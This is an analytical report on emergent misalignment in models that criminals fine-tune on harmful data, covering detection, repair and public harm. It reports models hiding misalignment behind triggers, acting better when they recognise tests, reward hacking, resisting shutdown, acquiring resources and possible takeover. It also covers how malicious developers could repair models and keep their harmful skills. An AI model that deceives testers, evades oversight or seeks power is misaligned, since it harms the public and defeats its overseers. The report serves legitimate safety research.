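A developer also can't use a model's size to decide whether it needs testing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds no clear relation between size and susceptibility. A 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral had the largest average change, at 0.57, compared with 0.31 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, changed by only 0.08. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 27 billion, hardly changed, possibly because the retraining method left much of its unusual design untouched. Other studies, including the one in *Nature*, have found more misalignment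 in larger or more capable models, so whether size matters remains an open question.

An operator may notice the damage from clumsy retraining before anyone runs a test. All eight models became less coherent on average, and two lost more than five percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Researchers work hard to distinguish this damage from misalignment. An operator who wants working malware has less reason to do so, because he will be dissatisfied with the model in either case.

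### Choosing where to look

Misaligned models tend to behave worst on prompts that resemble their training data, so a developer who knows what he trained on also knows roughly where to test. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* checked for this pattern on 822 real user prompts. The pattern was almost absent from the models' answers before retraining, so the retraining caused it.

The eight standard questions are short and conversational, so they resemble the training data of models trained on bad advice more than that of models trained on code. Rewriting advice as code while keeping its content sharply reduced misalignment on these questions. Across all the study's comparisons between the two formats, the average drop was 52.5%. Some of this drop may be a real reduction in harm, but some may occur only because the test no longer resembles the training.

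A careful developer with the model's weights and some machine learning experience can measure similarity as the study did. Or he can write test questions that look like his training examples. This takes no special skill, and he would do something like it anyway to check whether the model had learned its task.

The result is less reassuring for him about prompts far from the training data. Those prompts draw fewer malicious answers, so he needs more samples to find one, and he has far more prompts to check. Some of the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues describe stays hidden until a prompt contains the right cue. Betley and colleagues also report that fine-tuning can produce models that misbehave only when a message contains a particular trigger, such as a specific word. Without the trigger, p in the formula is close to zero, and no realistic number of answers will reveal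 the problem. Someone who downloads a model that a stranger has retrained should take the possibility of a hidden trigger more seriously than someone who chose the training data himself.

### Looking inside the model

Developers who have a model's weights can measure more than its answers, most simply by reading the probabilities it assigns to answers it does not give. Betley and colleagues measured how likely Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was to pick the misaligned option in a multiple-choice question. On this measure, versions trained on secure and on insecure code began to diverge after about 40 training steps. This method can detect a shift towards bad answers while they are still too rare to appear in a small sample, but only for options that the tester has written in advance.

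If a model writes out its reasoning, its developer can also search the reasoning for signs of another character. When Wang and colleagues did this with o3-mini, versions rewarded for bad advice mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than versions rewarded for good advice. Some called themselves "AntiGPT" or "DAN", names that users had invented for versions of ChatGPT without rules. A developer could find such mentions with a text search, although a model could be misaligned without mentioning its character.

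OpenAI's most advanced check uses the toxic persona, the internal feature that Wang and colleagues linked to emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 136 billion tokens of text, which gave them 2.1 million features of GPT-4o's internal activity. They then ran the original and retrained models on the 44 prompts and compared how active each feature was. The increase in the toxic persona's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison. Measurements on a single prompt were usually enough to classify a model accurately, whereas a single sampled answer from a misaligned model is often harmless.

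The feature's activity sometimes rose before the model's answers showed misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the activity had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score stayed at 0% until the researchers raised the share of bad examples. The feature was also more active than normal in the GPT-4o that had learned to cheat at coding, although that model had passed the main test. A developer who saw such a rise would have reason to investigate, but at 5% bad data the model might never misbehave.

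A small actor should not expect to reproduce a result this strong. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, that it was easy to see in the answers, and that they compared models before and after a brief, narrow retraining. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature still came 58th out of 2.1 million. But to show that it caused misalignment, they needed test prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. The feature was also fairly inactive in models that became both incoherent and somewhat nasty after training on human data.

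Some developers lack the access to check a model's internal activity for broad misalignment, and others lack the skill. Customers who retrain a model through a company's fine-tuning service normally see only its answers. Someone with an open-weight model can inspect everything but needs an autoencoder made for that model. Most small actors can't train one on the scale that OpenAI used. Google DeepMind has published ready-made autoencoders for some of its Gemma models, which removes much of the expense, but interpreting them still requires somebody who knows the research.

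A cheaper method averages a model's internal activity over its good answers and over its bad ones, then treats the difference between the two averages as a direction of misalignment. But a direction found in one model may not work for another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the directions from models trained on medical and on financial advice were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The direction from insecure code had a similarity of −0.04 with the medical one, so the two were practically unrelated. A gang that borrowed a detector built on bad medical advice might therefore miss the misalignment in a model it had trained on insecure code.

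Another method works backwards from bad answers to the training examples behind them. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared the changes that each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples would make to a model with the changes its known malicious answers would make. Given one insecure and one secure example at random, the method ranked the insecure one as closer to the malicious answers 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50% in either model. Because the method needs a collection of malicious answers to start from, it can help explain misalignment that someone has already found, but it cannot detect misalignment itself.

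### Free auditing tools

Anthropic has released two free programs that automate much of this work. Petri (October 2025) starts from a user's description of a situation in ordinary language. One model then simulates the people and software that the tested model interacts with over many turns, and another model scores the transcripts. Bloom (December 2025) starts from a description of a single behaviour, such as sabotage, then generates situations in which it might occur and estimates how often it does.

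These tools reduce the skill needed to test a model beyond the eight questions. Building a convincing simulated workplace used to be a research project, but a user of Petri can now get a rough one from a paragraph of instructions. He still has to install the software, connect it to his model and decide whether the results make sense, and long conversations cost more than one-line questions. The larger difficulty is knowing what to ask for. Someone who has never considered that his hacking assistant might report break-ins that never happened is unlikely to ask Petri to test for that.

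Unlike an honest tester, a criminal also has trouble getting the capable model needed to play the other characters, because the most capable models run on the servers of companies that can refuse to take part or notice what a customer is doing. He could use an open-weight model instead and accept a worse audit. It is unknown how well the tools work for inexperienced users or for detecting disloyalty to a criminal operator.

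### Models that recognise tests

A model could also pass a test because it recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues reported that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during testing that it thought it was being tested. The eight questions are probably among the easier tests to recognise, because they have been public since February 2025 and newer models may have read them in training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says it cannot rule out similar contamination of its own test items.

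But a model can recognise a test without hiding anything from the tester. The insecure-code models were openly malicious, which one would not expect of models trying to pass. Concealment would require a fairly stable aim, which they did not seem to have, and enough skill to pursue it. A small actor who retrains a modest open-weight model today therefore has little reason to fear deliberate concealment. This could change as open models improve. The usual test would then miss the most dangerous models, and developers who relied on it would be overconfident.

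A gang has one advantage over a laboratory in detecting misalignment, because it can observe its model on actual jobs and compare the results with what it knows from other sources. Researchers have to invent realistic situations, and small oddities can reveal that these are tests. The gang's model would be less able to detect when it is being checked, although one that behaved well on small jobs and badly on a large one would still pass the earlier checks.

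### Careless and careful developers

The second premise's plausibility depends on the developer as well as the model. Suppose a careless developer never tests his model, and his training has produced the crude kind of misalignment, in which the model gives openly malicious answers to ordinary questions. If 5% of the answers he reads are like this, he has a 95% chance of seeing one within the first 60, so his carelessness mostly delays the discovery. He may go much longer without noticing if he never reads the output, as with a scam chatbot that talks only to victims. The victims then receive the malicious answers, and he loses some income.

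The premise is false for a careful developer with the same model. He could find the problem in an afternoon for ten dollars, and by now he probably knows to look. He only needs to learn that something has gone wrong before he relies on the model, and he can do that without measuring the rate accurately or understanding its cause.

Concealed misalignment is harder to detect, whether a model hides its behaviour deliberately or shows it only in unusual conditions. A careless developer would probably miss it until an operation failed, and might then blame bad luck or an accomplice. A careful one could reduce the risk with broader tests, auditing tools and internal checks, but he could not rule it out, and neither can leading AI companies for their own models.

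The premise is therefore most plausible for models that do long tasks on their own and learned from a reward that was easy to cheat. The best example so far is the Anthropic model that looked well behaved in chat tests but misbehaved as an agent. A gang would have to test such a model on agent tasks to find the problem, which takes more money and skill than asking eight questions. Few small actors are likely to be training models this way yet. The more common project, retraining a downloaded model on a few thousand examples, mostly produces misalignment that the developer can find cheaply if he looks.

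## Whether retraining restores a model its developer can rely on

The third premise of the self-defeat argument is that a malicious developer can't easily repair a model that harmful training has misaligned. This looks false for misalignment that shows up in ordinary conversation, because a few hundred benign examples can remove nearly all of it. The premise is more plausible for prompts that resemble the harmful training data, where several of the usual remedies leave some misalignment in place. A criminal also needs more from a repair than a company does, because he wants the model to keep the harmful skill he trained it for.

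### Further training on benign examples

In the best-known repair, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After somewhere between 120 and 200 examples (the paper gives both figures), its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, lowered the score to 0.5%. This repair, which researchers call re-alignment, took at most about 3% as many examples as the harmful training, so anyone who could afford the harmful training could also afford to reverse it.

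On a broader set of 179 prompts, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to normal after about five times as much corrective training. The toxic persona feature also stayed more active than usual in the model trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues caution that light retraining may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

Similar repairs work on open models that a small actor could run. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to do one of four jobs harmfully (advising, tutoring, critiquing or summarising) in medicine, finance or sport, which made 12 combinations. They then retrained each misaligned model on good examples from each combination in turn, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to 240 prompts on 29 topics.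 Most of the benign sets brought the rate close to zero, whichever harmful data had caused the misalignment. A developer who doesn't know what went wrong could therefore fix most of the misalignment with whatever harmless data he has.

A developer can sometimes adjust a model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tested this on open models that had learned to give bad medical, legal or security advice. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature that the harmful training had suppressed cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. But results varied between model families, and in Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment. The method also requires that someone has already identified the model's features,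 so most small actors would find retraining easier.

### Why training tends to produce the broad kind

If training produced only the harm a malicious developer wanted, he would have nothing to repair. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why it usually produces other harmful behaviour too. As Dubiński and colleagues summarise the work, broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and fine-tuning produces the broad kind by default. So a model can apparently represent the narrow kind, even though ordinary training doesn't produce it.

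In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite the same work as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a model can fit the harmful examples with a smaller change, and the result is less sensitive to disturbance. This makes some intuitive sense, because a model that gives bad advice only about money has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to money, while a model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't have to learn the limit.

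Zhang and colleagues also tried to produce narrow misalignment themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice several times, varying how the pace of learning changed during training, and looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. The gaps they found shrank as they tested on more questions, and none was large enough to matter. This suggests that a developer is unlikely to get narrow misalignment by chance. It doesn't show that narrow misalignment is impossible, because the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and changing the pace of learning is a fairly weak intervention.

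### Returning to an earlier copy

Developers often save copies of a model during training. If the model learns the intended skill before it becomes broadly misaligned, one of those copies may have the skill without the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for such copies in the seven training runs on insecure code that had misaligned an open model. In five of the seven, a saved copy had at least 90% of the insecure-code skill and showed no significant broad misalignment. In the other two, the best copies had 75% and 87% of the skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't give them intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they trained that model more gently. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

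Using an earlier saved copy worked much less well for bad medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it became misaligned, on average before they had learned 40% of the task, and no saved copy combined 90% of the skill with normal behaviour. This may be partly because the test includes questions about harm and safety, so it comes close to measuring the bad advice itself. General untruthfulness appeared later, and in four of six cases an earlier copy avoided it. Still, a criminal who wants a model that gives bad advice has much less to gain from this method than one who wants insecure code.

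A copy saved earlier in training may also pass the ordinary test and still be misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts, written to draw out bad behaviour, on copies that had passed. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a version trained on secure code, but the copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. Stopping early seems to have prevented misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

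### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden misalignment after three other remedies: mixing benign examples into the harmful training, training on benign examples afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three improved the models' answers to ordinary questions but left conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data or carries some other cue.

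The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions. They then asked the models the eight standard questions, first plainly and then with an instruction to fill in a code template and return the answer as Python text. The instruction contains no harmful request, and GPT-4o without this training gives no misaligned answers under it. The table shows the results for mixing, for later benign training, and for training on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching.

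| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
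| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |

A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% benign data passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time when asked to answer in Python. Cutting the insecure share to a fifth barely lowered that rate, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. On some questions, intermediate mixtures with more benign examples produced misaligned answers more often than the 90% mixture did. The researchers found the same hidden misalignment in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 after mixing benign data with either insecure code or bad security advice.

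These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models showed mild misalignment on ordinary questions once three quarters of the training code was insecure. The difference may come from the benign data. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so all the examples were programming tasks. Dubiński and colleagues used chat, so a model could fit its training by behaving well in conversation and badly around code. If that is right, the chat examples mostly taught the model when to behave badly, rather than making it less inclined to do so.

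A shared format doesn't prevent this if the harmful examples have something else in common. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. With poisonous recipes making up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. So were 4.3% of the answers about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% of those about planning a seafood dinner with historical figures, although none of the three questions was a request for a recipe.

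Benign training after the harmful training worked far better than mixing the two. After GPT-4o trained on 10,000 benign chats, 0.41% of its answers under the coding instruction were misaligned, and most of those were answers to two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues report that, without such benign training, coding cues raise the rate in a GPT-4o trained on insecure code from 20% to 65%. The prompts may not match exactly, but the benign training evidently removed nearly all of the misalignment even under coding cues, where it was strongest.

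Dubiński and colleagues warn that a developer whose model passes the usual tests could miss the remaining 0.41% and wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. That is a fair worry for a company with millions of users, but a gang would probably not notice one odd answer in 240. A gang could also have managed the repair, since 10,000 examples is less than twice the size of the harmful training set.

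### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting is used during the harmful training instead of after it. The developer adds an instruction permitting the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, the training should change the model's general character less. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which this lowered misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to about 3%. MacDiarmid and colleagues report reductions of 75% to 90% at Anthropic, which has begun using the technique to train Claude.

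Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a cue for misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction telling it that it was a malicious assistant. The trained models behaved well without an instruction, but new instructions brought misalignment back at rates of up to 31%. Some of these instructions were harmless, such as telling the model to be honest and direct. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on versions trained on secure code.

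In one dataset, the assistant's answers to 90 personal questions match Hitler's biography. Models trained on it without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the training data. Inoculating them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. When the researchers put the instruction back, those nine models named Hitler nearly every time. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A differently worded inoculation did much better, as only instructions very close to it revived the persona, so one can't generalise much from either wording.

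Inoculation may have worked better in Anthropic's training because its models learn from answers they wrote themselves and write out their reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature separately, using models trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original inoculation instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. But training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model closer to what a small actor could run.

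Inoculation is also less useful to a criminal than to a company. Anthropic can train a model with an instruction that permits cheating and then never use that instruction with customers. But a fraudster's chatbot needs a standing instruction to pose as a bank, and the natural inoculation instruction for its training would be much the same. Every conversation would then include the strongest cue for the misbehavior that inoculation was meant to suppress. This is an inference from the trivia and Hitler experiments, since nobody seems to have tested inoculation on a model built for fraud.

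### Response length and near-instant re-alignment

Some of the evidence for very fast repair depends on an incidental feature of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the sequence in reverse, starting and ending with safe advice. The risky examples came from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025). These examples misalign small open models much more than insecure code does, so they are a harder test of repair.

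At first, brief retraining on good data seemed to have made the model immune to risky advice. The misalignment rate dropped sharply within 40 safe examples, and the model then stayed aligned through another full round of training on that advice.

Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They rewrote the safe answers to be as short as the risky ones and ran the cycle again. This time the second round of risky advice did misalign the model, so the immunity had come from the difference in length. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice. Longer answers give a model more text to learn from, which may be why 40 long safe answers outweighed 40 short risky ones, but the experiments don't settle this.

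Rao and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that rapid re-alignment itself largely disappears once the lengths match. The results in the body of the paper don't clearly support that, because the model still becomes aligned again after the correction. The main change is that it no longer stays aligned when harmful training resumes. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that a repair lasts, and less clear reason to doubt that it is fast or takes few resources. It also rests on one base model and the eight standard questions, with 50 answers to each.

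This explanation is unlikely to cover all re-alignment. Wang and colleagues got similar results by retraining on secure code and on health advice, and Askin and colleagues did so with most of 12 benign datasets. Length could have contributed to those results too, if the benign answers were consistently longer. But a small gang could still afford a repair that needed thousands of examples instead of dozens.

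The loss of immunity matters more to a developer who keeps training on harmful data. A fraudster who repairs his chatbot and later trains it on new scam conversations should expect the misalignment to return, and would have to repair the chatbot after each update. A company that retrains only on honest data does not have this problem.

### The developer's own prompts

Conditional misalignment is mainly a danger to people who don't know what a model was trained on. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone without the training data is unlikely to guess the cues that trigger it. A malicious developer who retrained the model himself can write tests that resemble his training data. If a quarter of the answers under a coding instruction are misaligned, he needs 11 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If the rate is 0.41%, he needs about 730, still fewer than the 800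 in an ordinary run of the test.

He will probably also come across the problem by accident. A hacker who trained an assistant on programming tasks will mostly give it programming tasks, so his everyday prompts will contain the cues that trigger the misalignment. A hidden fault therefore harms him more than it would a company whose customers rarely touch the affected subject, but he is also much more likely to notice it.

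The effect on a hacker's work is less certain, because these tests graded the model's opinions and not its code. If he asks for code and it works, he may never learn that the model has repugnant views, and he may not care.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily between topics than between kinds of task, and that models that learned to give bad advice also tended to tutor badly. The operator of a scam chatbot asks it about different topics than his victims do, but a chatbot that gives bank customers harmful advice may be more likely to give him harmful advice about his server than to summarise a document badly for him.

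Inoculation can create cues that nobody would predict even from knowing the training data, such as an instruction that says the opposite of the one in the data. A cue may also be too rare to turn up in the developer's tests or daily work, and first appear during an operation that he can't repeat. If he downloaded a model in which a stranger had planted a trigger, retraining may not remove it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they were given a chosen trigger, and in some of those models the behaviour survived later safety training.

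### Keeping the harmful skill

Most research on re-alignment measures how often the repaired model gives misaligned answers, but not whether it can still do the harmful job it was trained for. A company repairing a model is happy to lose whatever it learned from bad data, but a malicious developer would want the model to keep the ability to do that job.

Wang and colleagues are an exception. They compared their two repaired versions of GPT-4o, and the one retrained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one retrained on health advice. They suggest that benign examples from the original subject reverse the harmful training, while examples from other subjects mainly stop it from spreading. The comparison covers only one model and one fairly simple skill, but it indicates that a repair can remove some of what the developer trained for, and that how much it removes depends on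 the repair.

The developer may therefore struggle to remove the misalignment and keep the harmful skill. Retraining on examples close to the harmful task may remove both, while unrelated examples may leave more of the skill and perhaps more of the conditional misalignment, since both depend on the same thing the model learned about code. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring the harmful skill and the response to training cues in the same retrained model. If the two survived or disappeared together, the third premise would be considerably stronger than it looks now.

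*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an intervention on a model's internal activity that stopped broad misalignment from forming. The score for the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn also fell to zero, but the paper warns against treating this as independent evidence that the narrow behaviour was lost. Both scores depend on the same grading of how well aligned the answers are, so anything that made the model better behaved overall would lower both.

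Earlier copies provide the clearest evidence that a developer can avoid the dilemma, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured skill and misalignment together. In most of their runs on insecure code, an earlier copy kept nearly all of the skill. But they measured how reliably models wrote insecure code, which is much easier than running a fraud or breaking into a network. A 10% loss of skill might matter more in a task with many steps.

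Retraining could also bring back refusals, which would make a model less useful to the many criminals who would want a helpful-only or jailbroken one. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training partly restored the safeguards of open models that had learned to answer harmful requests, often with a small loss of general usefulness. But a criminal has an obvious reason not to use safety data, and neither secure code nor ordinary health advice teaches a model to refuse. It is unclear whether training on such data would bring refusals back anyway. The insecure-code models are a poor test because they mostly still refused harmful requests before they were retrained.

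### Models and misalignment with evidence of cheap repair

The strongest evidence that a little retraining can repair a model comes from GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. Two teams almost eliminated its misalignment on ordinary questions, and one of them showed that little remained when the prompt contained a coding cue. Few criminals could do the same, though. Dubiński and colleagues had access to fine-tuning without safety filters through an OpenAI programme for researchers. A small actor with openly harmful data is more likely to need an open-weight model.

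Askin and colleagues provide good evidence that, in open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, benign training removes misalignment on average across a wide range of prompts. But a model can be aligned on average and still be misaligned on prompts close to its harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues found this in DeepSeek-V3.1 after benign training, though that model has 671 billion parameters and needs hardware that most gangs don't have. How much misalignment remains on such prompts in smaller models is unknown. When the harmful training uses insecure code, the problem may hardly arise in many of these models, because that training often fails to misalign them.

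There is much less evidence that retraining can cheaply repair models that learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. After further safety training, the reward-hacking model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied kept up to 70% of its misalignment in some tests where it worked as an agent. Anthropic had far more money and expertise than any gang, yet this repair failed in agent work, where a disloyal model would do its operator the most harm. Inoculation has to be part of the training from the start, so it can't repair a model that has already learned to cheat.

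When repair fails, the developer can start again from the original download, but whether that helps depends on what caused the misalignment. He can change a careless reward or a badly chosen dataset. But if the behaviour he needs is what misaligned the model, as it might be for someone selling deliberately harmful medical advice, a second attempt on similar data will probably misalign it again.

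## Whether a disloyal, capable model is more dangerous to the public

The fourth premise of the self-defeat argument is that a disloyal model harms the public less than a loyal one would. This is probably true of most models that a small actor could retrain today, because a faulty tool mainly spoils its owner's plans. It is much less likely to hold for a capable agent (a model that takes a long series of actions towards a goal with little supervision), especially one that can obtain computers and money for itself. How much this matters in either case depends on how often developers manage to repair their models.

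### A simple model of expected harm

Let q be the chance that a malicious developer's model is loyal. Then:

expected harm = q × (harm if loyal) + (1 − q) × (harm if disloyal)

Disloyalty helps the public only if a disloyal model does less harm than a loyal one. The table shows two cases with illustrative figures in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Harm if loyal | Harm if disloyal | Expected harm at q = 0.5 | Expected harm at q = 0.95 |
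|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tool | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 9.55 |
| Capable agent | 100 | 1,000 | 550 | 145 |

The weak tool might be a scam chatbot that either cheats people as planned or drives them away. If it has an even chance of being loyal, its expected harm is 5.5, a little over half that of a reliable version. The same chance of disloyalty raises the capable agent's expected harm from 100 to 550.

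The last column shows expected harm if the developer repairs 90% of failures, which seems plausible for ordinary retraining because benign examples remove most misalignment with little effort. The chance of loyalty then rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The weak tool's expected harm climbs back to 9.55 and the capable agent's falls to 145, so repair undoes most of the decrease in harm that disloyalty caused for the weak tool and most of the increase it caused for the capable agent.

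This is because the formula for expected harm can be rearranged as the harm from a loyal model plus (1 − q) × (harm if disloyal − harm if loyal). The sign of the difference between the two harms determines whether disloyalty helps or hurts the public, and the chance of disloyalty, 1 − q, scales the effect. Repair lowers that chance without changing the difference, so it shrinks either the benefit or the extra danger by the same 90%. Critics of the self-defeat argument may argue both that developers can repair their models and that disloyal models are more dangerous. These objections partly offset each other, because few disloyal models remain where repair works.

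An official has to consider many developers at once. With these figures and no repair, disloyalty prevents 4.5 units of public harm for each weak tool and adds 450 for each capable agent, so one capable agent for every hundred weak tools would cancel the benefit. Repair doesn't change that ratio if it works equally well in both cases. The premise could therefore be false of malicious projects as a whole even if it is true of nearly every one.

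Repair probably doesn't work equally well on all failures, because a developer is more likely to notice crude ones. The failures that remain in a capable agent may be the ones it concealed, which could also be the most harmful. If those did 5,000 units of harm each instead of 1,000, the expected harm after repair would be 345 units, more than three times the harm from a loyal agent.

The formula also applies only to models that somebody uses. A developer who notices a failure and can't repair it may discard the model, which then does no further harm. He may also switch to a model that someone else has jailbroken, which brings the harm back to roughly what a loyal model would cause.

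### Misbehaviour without a goal

Most of the evidence on retrained models suggests that they belong in the first row of the table. Betley and colleagues contrast emergent misalignment with reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, two older concerns in which a model competently pursues a goal that its trainers did not intend. The insecure-code models did not seem to be pursuing any goal. A model that suggests a hitman in one answer and gives decent advice in the next isn't following a plan, and without a plan it has no reason to gather money or resist a shutdown.

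Such misbehaviour can still affect what a model does as well as what it says. The insecure-code models differed markedly from the controls on Machiavelli, a benchmark that measures how far a model violates ethical norms in social decisions. The team also retrained a base version of Alibaba's Qwen coding model on insecure code and asked it what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers listed benign plans but included a command that deletes the files on a computer. The researchers did not count these answers as emergent misalignment because they closely resembled the training data. However, a hacking assistant with permission to run commands might execute such a command, and the deleted files would probably belong to its operator.

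A failed tool is worse than a working one only if its errors hurt more people than the planned crime would have, or hurt them more severely. This seems unlikely for a fraud. It is even less likely for a plan to kill large numbers of people, because almost any malfunction would reduce the harm. Malware that spreads by itself is a possible exception, since a mistake could remove a limit its author wanted and let it infect far more computers than he meant to attack.

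Loss of control also doesn't have to hurt anyone. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a state in which a system has gone so far outside its limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse outcomes he does not want. The paper's warning scale runs from 0 to 5, and measurable harm first appears at level 4. The lower levels cover misbehaviour in research settings and scattered incidents in deployed systems. A gang could therefore lose control of a model in this sense without anyone outside the gang noticing.

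The same paper lists seven indicators of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that each has appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed systems. Two are particularly useful for distinguishing a dangerous agent from a bad tool: acquiring resources without permission, and acting to avoid shutdown or correction. The standard tests of emergent misalignment provide little evidence about either.

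### Agents that pursue goals

Concern about capable agents predates research on emergent misalignment. Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The definition applies whether or not the system is loyal, so it covers both an AI that faithfully carries out a genocidal order and one that causes a catastrophe nobody asked for.

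Bengio thinks the most likely rogue AIs are goal-driven. In the early months of ChatGPT's popularity, he judged that language models had little or no agency. But he pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that prompts a language model to work towards a goal, as evidence that people could turn them into agents. Companies now routinely train models to work as agents, so his judgment about language models is much less reassuring today.

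He also worries about subgoals, the intermediate steps a system chooses for itself. In one of his examples, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure decides it needs more experience and data, comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles, and acts in ways its commanders never intended. Similarly, a gang's agent might break into thousands of unrelated computers because it needs them for a theft. It would still be pursuing the gang's goal, but it would do more damage and attract more police attention than the gang wanted.

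One could defend the fourth premise by arguing that badly designed software tends to do nothing in particular, and that murderous behaviour is too specific to arise from a bug. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Steven Byrnes responds to this objection. He agrees that some flaws would produce a program that isn't intelligent and perhaps doesn't even work, but argues that others would leave a capable system with a dangerous goal.

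His argument draws on three familiar ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people wanted once a system optimises for it. Instrumental convergence is the observation that power and resources help with nearly any goal. If all three are right, a developer can easily produce a power-seeking AI by accident.

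This suggests that errors benefit the public when they make a model less capable, but not when they only change its goals. Many retrained models remain quite competent, but so far they don't appear to have stable goals of any kind.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have radically nonhuman motivations by default. He also thinks small actors may eventually be able to build it. He estimates that even small companies or individuals can probably afford enough chips to match the computing a human brain does over a lifetime, or will be able to within a decade. But they lack the right algorithm. If he is right, the discovery of that algorithm could quite suddenly move some small actors from the weak case to the capable one.

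Byrnes adds that the danger is slightly lower while AIs need people to generate electricity and make chips, because an AI that killed those people would destroy itself. He calls this "murder-suicide" and thinks it is unlikely to happen by accident, though a human who wanted everyone dead could still cause it. He expects the dependence to last for years but perhaps not decades, and he thinks a power-seeking AI might entrench itself in the meantime.

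Even an AI takeover that left most people alive would be far worse than ordinary crime. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that expecting a takeover to kill 90% of humanity rather than 25% should make little difference to most people's decisions. Humans would lose their power over the future either way. Very few small actors could do comparable damage with a loyal model.

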